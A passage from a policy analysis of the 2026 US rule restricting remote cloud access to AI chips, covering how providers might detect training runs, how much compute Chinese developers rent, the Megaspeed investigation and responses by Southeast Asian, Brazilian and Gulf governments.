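| 16-bit numbers, 25 to 50 percent of peak | 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit numbers, peak speed | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers, 25 to 50 percent of peak | 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The threshold in Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, falls in the middle of this range. If Nscale knew only which chips its customer used and for how many hours, it could not tell whether the customer had exceeded the threshold. It also could not tell whether the customer had trained anything, so the lowest possible figure for a training run is zero.

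Estimates like this are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of peak, but using the H100's usual 16-bit peak speed, the result is about 38,000. An error of that size matters only for customers close to a threshold.

A provider can narrow its estimate of how much computation a customer has used. Chips have built-in counters that record how much work they do, and power draw gives a rougher estimate because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work. But even an exact total would not show how many jobs it covers, since a customer could use 10²⁶ operations on one huge model or on a thousand small experiments.

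*LLMPrism* (2025) describes a troubleshooting tool that uses network traffic to identify training jobs when the provider knows only which machines each customer has rented. Chips working on the same job exchange data with each other and not with chips on other jobs, so the tool groups the chips that communicate, then uses the cluster's physical layout to merge the groups into complete jobs. A provider could use the same method to divide a customer's chip-hours among its jobs without reading any of the data.

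### Telling training from serving

During training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate how to correct its parameters, combine their corrections and update the model. In a big run, they repeat this about once a second. Power draw rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results. A model that serves users has no corrections to calculate, and its requests arrive at irregular times from outside the data center. The length of the numbers used in the calculations doesn't reliably show whether a model is being trained or serving users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although many people assume that training needs longer numbers than serving.

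The crudest test measures only a job's size. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose comparing each job's total operations, speed and network bandwidth with a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds would count as training, and a job above one or two would be examined further. Seferis and Fist correctly argue that customers can add fake activity to hide a training run but can't remove the computing it needs. However, a popular chatbot running on a large cluster could also exceed all three thresholds. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they think missing a dangerous training run would be worse.

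Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained software to distinguish AI training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The software was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. On undisguised jobs, it was nearly perfect even on a GPU model that was not in its training data.

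A 3 percent false alarm rate can still mean that most flagged customers are not training models. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 customers are training models, the software would correctly flag at most 20 and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 980. The rate applies to 30-second recordings, and a provider could combine thousands of them for each customer. That would remove random errors, but not errors caused by programs that always look like training.

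The software did worse when the researchers disguised the training. The hardest disguises were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the software. It detected between 43 and 87 percent of the training hidden this way when the type of disguise was new to it. Larger jobs were harder to hide, and the software recognized at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, though the largest machine in the experiment had only eight.

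Someone who controls the whole machine can also fake the chip's readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, serving and everything else with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. After they prepared it for attempts to disguise training, it caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four types of disguise they tried. Under the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, or at least 98 percent with an additional check. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

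Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether software could tell if a customer's work matched what the customer had declared. The software learned only from recordings of permitted work, so he didn't have to guess how someone might hide training. In a day of tests on one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among ordinary serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The initial recordings must contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the software can learn to ignore training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

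A sensor on every chip would be expensive, and a colocation landlord may have no access to the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole facility instead. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings was enough to detect at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can also set off the detector, and nobody has shown that the detector works on a real building.

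A provider can probably recognize an ordinary large training run, and hiding one seems expensive. But the experiments on real hardware used at most eight chips at a time, and a provider would want results from a cluster of thousands of chips before accusing a customer.

### Which threshold fails

A rule can set a threshold on total operations, as Biden's order did, or on the computing power available at one time, as the 2026 remote access rule does. Recognizing training doesn't help if the customer uses several providers and stays under the threshold at each one.

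| What the customer does | Threshold on total operations | Threshold on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a run from one provider to the next | Fails unless providers share records | Works if each stage uses a large cluster |
| Splits a run among providers at the same time | Fails unless providers share records | Fails unless providers share records |
| Trains across one provider's distant sites | Works if the provider adds them up | Works if the provider adds them up |
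| Mixes training with generating text | Depends on what counts | Works |
| Fine-tunes a model trained elsewhere | Fails | Usually fails |
| Rents bare metal | Provider knows only the ceiling | Works |

A customer can easily move a training run between providers by training for a few months with one, then copying the partly trained model to another and continuing. Each provider counts only the operations in its own part of the run, but the customer still needs a large cluster at every stage. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record computing speed as well as total operations.

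Splitting a training run among providers at the same time used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange corrections after every step, and ordinary internet links are too slow for that. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before sharing its results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, developed at Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method was used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with results as good as training in one place. At 16 bits per parameter, a full copy of that model is 24 gigabytes and takes between 40 seconds and two minutes to send over such a link.

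A provider could notice transfers that large if they happened regularly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. It warns that this will be difficult unless providers share information, and that customers could probably mask the pattern.

Seferis and Fist would have providers report every large job to a central body, which would add up each customer's jobs. They suggest a reporting threshold of 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the order's, to catch the pieces of a split run. They admit that their method would fail if the sites needed to exchange almost no data. They doubted that this was close, because the experiments they knew of used small models and a few dozen chips. The Google result gives less reason for that doubt, although a model with 12 billion parameters is still small compared with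 leading models.

Their method also assumes that fewer than ten providers can handle a leading training run. Heim and colleagues argue similarly that if the threshold is just above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a cheater would have to find more than ten big providers. This argument works for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not for one of 758 H100s, because many more companies can rent out 700 chips. Ten such rentals total 7,000 H100s, which can perform 10²⁵ operations in six weeks at 40 percent of peak. BIS counts linked data centers together, but an operator in Johor can't easily tell whether its customer's machines are working with another company's machines in Jakarta.

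Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model writes eight tokens for every one it learns from, nearly three quarters of the operations go into writing, which looks much like serving a chatbot. A developer could also do the writing at one provider and the learning at another. Whether such a run crosses a threshold on total operations depends on whether the rule counts the writing. A capacity threshold avoids this question because it counts the chips regardless of their use.

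Fine-tuning is the hardest case for both kinds of threshold. A developer can download a strong model that someone else trained and adapt it with very little computing. Fine-tuning a model of Kimi K2's size on 10 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what the original training took. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s could finish in under two hours. A power meter might show that fine-tuning was under way, but not which model the customer started with or what the finished one can do. Seferis and Fist point out that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training easily and cheaply.

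### Keeping customers' secrets

Many customers don't want their provider to study their work, let alone report it to a government. A competitor can learn a good deal from the size and timing of a training run, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some usage records might reveal details of the customer's data. Sensors can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a neural network's structure and parameters, so a sensor installed to check for training could also help someone steal the model. A slow meter for the whole building is safer because it records much less detail.

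Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report less by keeping their records private and contacting the government only when they have good reason to suspect a violation. Providers could also publish combined figures for all their customers, which would show officials how fast demand is growing without identifying individual customers.

Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with code numbers in the reports to the central body. That would protect small customers reasonably well, but it would do less for a company renting 50,000 chips, because so few customers rent that many that others in the industry could probably guess its identity. Export controls also depend on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so someone would have to match the code number to a real company before BIS could act. Every provider would also have to use the same code for the same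 customer, and a group that rents through several subsidiaries might get several codes.

Providers that share customer records directly could break US antitrust law, which is why Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on what providers may exchange. Catching split runs also conflicts with protecting privacy. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, argue for monitoring use below the threshold, because that is where the pieces of a split run would be. But most customers below the threshold are doing nothing wrong, and the lower the monitoring starts, the more of them it covers.

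Heim and colleagues propose that a US provider could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would share some of the information with the US government. This might reassure a French developer, but it would not work for a Chinese one, because the United States would be unlikely to rely on the Chinese government to pass on the reports.

Confidential computing might let a customer prove facts about its work, such as how many operations a training run took, while keeping its code, data and model secret. The chip runs the customer's program in a sealed area that the provider can't read, and produces a signed statement about what ran there. Nvidia's H100 already has such an area. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on checking training runs than on checking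 finished models.

The same technology can also make oversight harder. If a customer uses the sealed area without agreeing to prove anything, the provider knows less than before, so a rule would have to make the signed statement a condition of the rental. A Chinese developer would then have to rely on an American chip to protect its data, and the US government would have to trust that the developer had not found a way to forge the statement.

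## Does restricting rented compute slow foreign developers?

Checking customers and monitoring for training runs is worthwhile only if losing access to rented chips slows foreign developers. The case for restriction depends on four claims: that leading models need huge amounts of computing power, that Chinese developers rent a large share of theirs, that they can't soon replace what they rent, and that the gain to US security outweighs the drawbacks.

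Tan reports that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has warned of Chinese-aligned groups using gaps in the rules to reach sensitive US technology. IAPS, a think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that BIS needs clear authority over remote access to keep barred users off the most advanced chips. Another think tank, the Institute for Progress, produced several of the estimates in this debate. On the other side, Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use American chips come to depend on American technology, and cloud providers complain about cost and confusion.

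### Does computing power decide who leads?

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Taken alone, these figures might suggest that computing power is unimportant.

Chinese developers stay close to American ones largely because following takes fewer resources than leading. They read American research, copy proven methods, and train on the answers of stronger models, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States in these ways. On that estimate, the current gap is about half what it would be without copying.

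Each step up in ability also takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so it helps to measure a loss of chips in time. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, losing a third of it sets the developer back by seven months, which is a meaningful delay but not enough to stop it from competing.

A single rental may be large enough to matter. INF Tech used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. At 40 percent of peak speed, 2,300 B200s could perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations of Kimi K2's training in about 17 days. Tan mentions the view that INF Tech's chips could adapt a leading model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which seems to underestimate them. However, newer flagship models are bigger, and developers also run many experiments before the final training run.

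Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects limits on remote access to matter most for pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Defenses against distillation should have an effect sooner, because they interfere with the refinement that follows pretraining.

### How much Chinese developers rent

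The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. TechSpot's summary of the report described a steady shift abroad after Washington took steps to tighten its controls. A Reuters source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and favors overseas providers.

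These accounts rely on unnamed people, but there is some technical evidence too. ChinaTalk reported in November that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, had found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers can't legally buy Blackwells, so they would have had to rent or smuggle them. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

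Nobody publishes a count of rented chips, so estimates of the total involve a lot of guesswork. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, added up the chips China had bought legally, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad, and converted them into H100-equivalents based on their speed with 8-bit numbers. For rentals, it gave each known or reported project a range of possible sizes, added an allowance for undiscovered projects, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges.

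A colleague worked backward from the computing power that Chinese models seemed to need and reached almost the same total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That supports the total but provides little evidence of how much of it China rents. The smuggling estimate is especially unstable. News of a single alleged $2.6 billion scheme raised the median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

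King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set lower and upper limits on that amount. Her lower figure is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. Her upper figure is all commercially rentable AI chips worldwide, minus those that leading American developers use. She thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure.

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027 and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites the institute's estimate that nearly a quarter of China's current supply is rented and a fifth is smuggled.

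In *No Red Flags*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis looked for smuggled chips in trade statistics (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. The study found that China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports with China. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. But trade data can't show which of those chips needed a license or whether they had one.

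| Estimate | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 0.6 to 1.8 million), about 36% of supply | 452,000 (range 194,000 to 1.35 million), about 16% |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents; a fifth of supply, a third of what can train leading models | No estimate |
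| Institute for Progress, current supply | Nearly a quarter | A fifth |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | Nearly a third | 7% |
| SemiAnalysis, December 2026 | No estimate | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips |

In ChinaTalk's two estimates, the rented amount rose slightly between April and November, but its share fell from over a third to a fifth because the newer model uses a much higher figure for China's total chips. The institute's two smuggling figures are hard to compare because one covers all computing power and the other covers only "advanced" computing power.

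SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, at roughly 758 H100s per megawatt. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling. If SemiAnalysis is right, China has more chips at home to fall back on, and losing the rented ones will slow its developers less.

Around a third seems a reasonable estimate of the rented share of compute used to train leading models. Rented chips tend to be newer than Chinese ones and sit in larger clusters.

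### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean company, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It buys Nvidia chips, puts them in data centers and rents them out. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba is its largest customer and lent it money in June 2024. Most companies then believed it was legal to keep chips in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba, but if Megaspeed sent the chips on to China without a license, it broke US export controls.

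The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation involving Megaspeed. It began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. BIS agents then inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. The departments have not brought a charge in this statement, but they promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

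The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed helped move around $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies this and says BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia all inspected its sites and found no violations. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reported Nvidia's statement that investigators had examined and "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, but that conclusion looks premature at best given the criminal investigation.

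Nvidia's "no sell" decision doesn't seem to have stopped Megaspeed from getting its chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The *New York Times* reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship.

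On 24 November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Such a judgment about risk needs much less proof than a conviction. So far, landlords and lenders have acted faster than prosecutors. After the listing, DayOne, a data center owner, told its lenders that it was ending contracts under which Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*.

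### What could replace the rented chips

Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, but they are slower and scarce. David Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States.

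Memory is a major bottleneck, as SemiAnalysis predicted in an earlier study of Huawei's production. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable because of manufacturing problems. SMIC, the chip manufacturer Huawei relies on, also can't expand quickly.

Chinese tech companies are shifting spending to domestic chips anyway. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and rentals in 2027, but may shift up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), relaying Reuters, says Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But Tencent is likely to spend less in total in 2027 than in 2026, which suggests it doesn't expect to find enough chips in China.

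A developer could also bring its training home and use the Nvidia chips already in China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of them, and many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing has in effect blocked their import. Serving models on Chinese chips would free Nvidia chips for training, and serving is the easier of the two to move. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to serve one of its models on Huawei chips.

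SemiAnalysis thinks developers may train in China and serve users from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The November rule also covers serving, but serving is much easier to divide than a single large training run because each copy of a finished model can answer users by itself. A developer could put copies in many unconnected data centers and stay under the threshold at each.

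More efficient models also help. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models with two to three trillion. Chinese developers have repeatedly built capable models with few chips, though American developers can use the same techniques on far more hardware.

Renting elsewhere is a weaker option than it sounds. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, thinks middlemen could lease it in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. But the rule applies in those places too, so going there helps only with small rentals, or if the provider doesn't know or doesn't ask who its customer is. (Data centers inside the United States remain outside the rule.)

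These substitutes help some companies much more than others. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than developers that train on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware do. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Alibaba has other income and its own chip unit. Moonshot has neither, and a small company that can't release new models may struggle to raise money.

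### How long a delay

In November, ChinaTalk used a model to estimate how many months later China's computing power will reach a given level because of the rule, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping roughly half of rented computing power.

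Whether the rule stops that much depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how strictly it reads the exception for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor linked to Chinese tenants, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts a loose claim that the chips at those sites are used only to recommend videos, a large part of the rented supply could escape the rule. Smuggling would reduce the rule's effect further.

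The model estimates delays in computing power. The delay in what Chinese AI models can do would probably be shorter, because developers can still copy others' work. Six months therefore looks more like an upper estimate of lost progress under moderately good enforcement than a forecast.

### The first weeks under the rule

By 5 December 2026, the rule had been in force for 16 days. Suppliers reacted well before any Chinese developer had to stop using rented compute. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that they couldn't ship servers already on order. A cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a license "while the 90-day clock is ticking".

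Some sellers went further than the law, refusing to supply chips to cloud companies if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report described in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia had already begun requiring partners to give 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients, a condition that closely matches BIS's 50 percent test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

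Lenders have also put on hold a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company buying chips to serve ByteDance, and are reviewing a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centers in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At late November's hourly price, that would be enough to rent about 200,000 B300s for a year. But some of that business is only delayed, and providers may find other customers for some of the chips.

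Asian providers have already been offering spare capacity to American buyers, the head of the trading startup Liquid Compute said in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. His company's index of B300 rental prices fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. However, the price had started falling before the rule came out, and it was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

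Analysts expect data center growth in Southeast Asia to slow, but few predict a collapse. Projects for large American cloud companies are largely unaffected, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports, while operators with Chinese tenants face the most uncertainty. A slowdown would matter greatly to Malaysia, where data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

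The evidence about Chinese developers is mostly predictions. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips, which could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November and may not appear until early 2027 or later. A source told Reuters that defenses against distillation had already delayed the model, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to the rule.

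Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate the effect of US restrictions. A company that has fallen behind schedule may blame the restrictions, and one that needs investors may play the problem down.

Chinese developers can often keep training on chips they already rent until the license deadline of 17 February 2027. VOA reported that guidance dated 1 December repeated this deadline, but BIS's news page didn't list the guidance. The effect on finished models will appear later, perhaps in the second half of 2027.

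### Is the delay worth the cost?

Supporters argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental, since a bought or rented chip can train the same model. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House bill on remote access, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Tan adds that the Pentagon uses the same chips for work on automated targeting, and that American developers could lose customers if Chinese rivals catch up sooner.

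There is less direct evidence of military use. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) points to a route by which American chips reach institutions that the US government distrusts, but it concerns purchases rather than rentals. The big renters are companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which mostly serve consumers and businesses. The stronger security argument is that most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download, including the Chinese military, so slowing the developers also slows improvements in the models the military can get for free.

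Nvidia has warned, however, that cutting off rented Blackwells will only make China build its own chips faster. Tencent's budget seems to support the warning. But Beijing was pushing companies toward Chinese chips before November, even blocking H200s that Washington had agreed to sell. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thinks China has the same goal but a shorter schedule, and is trying to end its dependence within two or three years. Extra orders could help Chinese chip factories a great deal over five or ten years, but they can't do much in the near term because the factories already lack memory and production capacity.

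Tan also describes a worry that Washington can use this threat only once. A license system weakens that objection somewhat, because BIS can still approve or refuse individual rentals and can trade approvals for concessions. Retaliation is a more serious problem. China controls 93 percent of global magnet manufacturing, which American defense companies depend on, and it restricted rare earth exports after the US expanded the controls in 2025. A long cut-off of these supplies could easily harm US security more than a few months' delay in Chinese AI would help it.

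Others doubt that chip controls can achieve much alone. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) includes an expert comment arguing that the controls won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is probably true, but a delay can still be valuable. If an American model is very good at breaking into computers, six more months before a Chinese equivalent appears would give defenders time to fix the flaws the American model finds.

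The case for restriction is therefore fairly strong for the largest training runs over the next two years, when Chinese chips are least able to replace rented compute. It is weaker for a rental of 758 H100s that serves an ordinary chatbot, because the restriction delays the developer only slightly and the provider still has to find a new customer or apply for a US license.

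## How foreign governments respond

The 2026 remote access rule applies mainly to data centers outside the United States. The governments of the countries that host them can respond in five main ways. They can help the United States enforce the rule, bargain for an exemption, use their own laws to forbid companies to comply, retaliate against the United States in another area, or build computing capacity that US rules don't cover. Most governments combine several of these.

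### Cooperation in Southeast Asia and Brazil

Malaysia chose to cooperate almost at once. On 18 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with the rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he argued that operators who want American chips have to follow American rules. That argument works well enough for new purchases, but it doesn't explain why Malaysian companies should accept new conditions on chips they bought before the rule existed.

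Johari did not accept all of Washington's claims. He had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had reexported chips. He also wanted the US government to check buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies were importing chips.

Malaysia had tried to reassure Washington before, when it began requiring permits for US-made high-performance AI chips on 14 July 2025. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, described the permits as covering chips that enter or leave the country, but The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* lists only exports, transshipments and transits. On The Sun's account, a data center that imports chips and keeps them needs no permit. MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, expected "zero impact" on domestic data centers and hoped the measure would placate the United States. But the permits targeted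 smuggling and did not address the renting of chips, and 16 months later BIS put Malaysia on its list of high-risk countries.

Malaysia plans a law requiring data centers to disclose how much electricity they use and how many US-controlled chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Operators had never been required to disclose this information, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, but operators with large Chinese customers need US licenses by 17 February. Malaysia may therefore have little information of its own to offer when BIS decides on the first licenses.

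Malaysia has promised more than US law requires in one respect. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and related companies, Malaysia said it would tell data centers not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. An Entity List designation restricts items but generally not services.

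Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, responded on the day BIS released the rule. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement of 16 November saying that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws. That warning stops short of a promise to enforce US law. Singapore has also started negotiating with Washington over "trusted access" to chips for its companies.

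Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer scrutiny of data centers and action against any that reexport chips. In May 2026, Thailand's investment board had already begun working with customs officers to stop chips passing through to China, and it ended tax breaks for companies that only assemble imported parts and ship them on. According to The Nation's *Thailand Crackdown*, the board nevertheless calls neutrality between the United States and China essential. Thailand can police smuggling and stay neutral fairly easily, because smuggling embarrasses all sides, but turning away a Chinese company that rents chips openly is harder to present as neutral.

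Indonesia was less receptive at first. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, told The Jakarta Post in *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) that the country was nonaligned and used its chips in line with international law. Ten days later she announced three steps, which the news site JawaPos described in *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026): ministries would agree on a common position, the government would strengthen enforcement, and it would open talks with Washington about licenses. She also asked operators to find out what customers use computing power for, a principle the ministry calls "Know Your Customer's Workload". BIS mostly asks who the customers are, so Indonesia's request is more demanding on paper.

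Export control laws vary across Southeast Asia. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes the researcher Maria Monica Wihardja as saying that Indonesia has no dedicated export control law and that Thailand has not fully implemented its own. Singapore and Malaysia have working systems. The difference matters because BIS considers a country's export controls and its cooperation when it reviews license applications, so a government that cooperates can improve its own companies' chances of getting chips.

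Brazil set up a task force under two ministers and played down the rule, noting that it requires authorization and is not a ban. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the US government listed Brazil because its data center industry is growing fast and because Huawei runs cloud services there. The Brazilian software association ABES complained that local companies need licenses while subsidiaries of American companies don't. It wants Brazil to offer cooperation on export controls in return for better access.

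### Bargaining for exemptions

The United Arab Emirates has bargained more successfully than any other government. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its stakes in Chinese companies. The UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s to G42, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. It approved the same amount for Humain, a Saudi company that had vowed not to buy from Huawei. Each company's chips total about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's default allocation for a whole country.

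When BIS raised the UAE's export status in July 2026, it exempted a group of companies, eight of them American, from chip licenses. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval for only 270 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). To stay approved after 6 April 2027, they must either become "U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define how a company would become one. They might have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or change their shareholders.

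The UAE's exemption also covers only the country license requirement. Section 744.24 applies to data centers everywhere, so G42 still can't freely import chips to rent 1,000 H100s to a developer in Shanghai.

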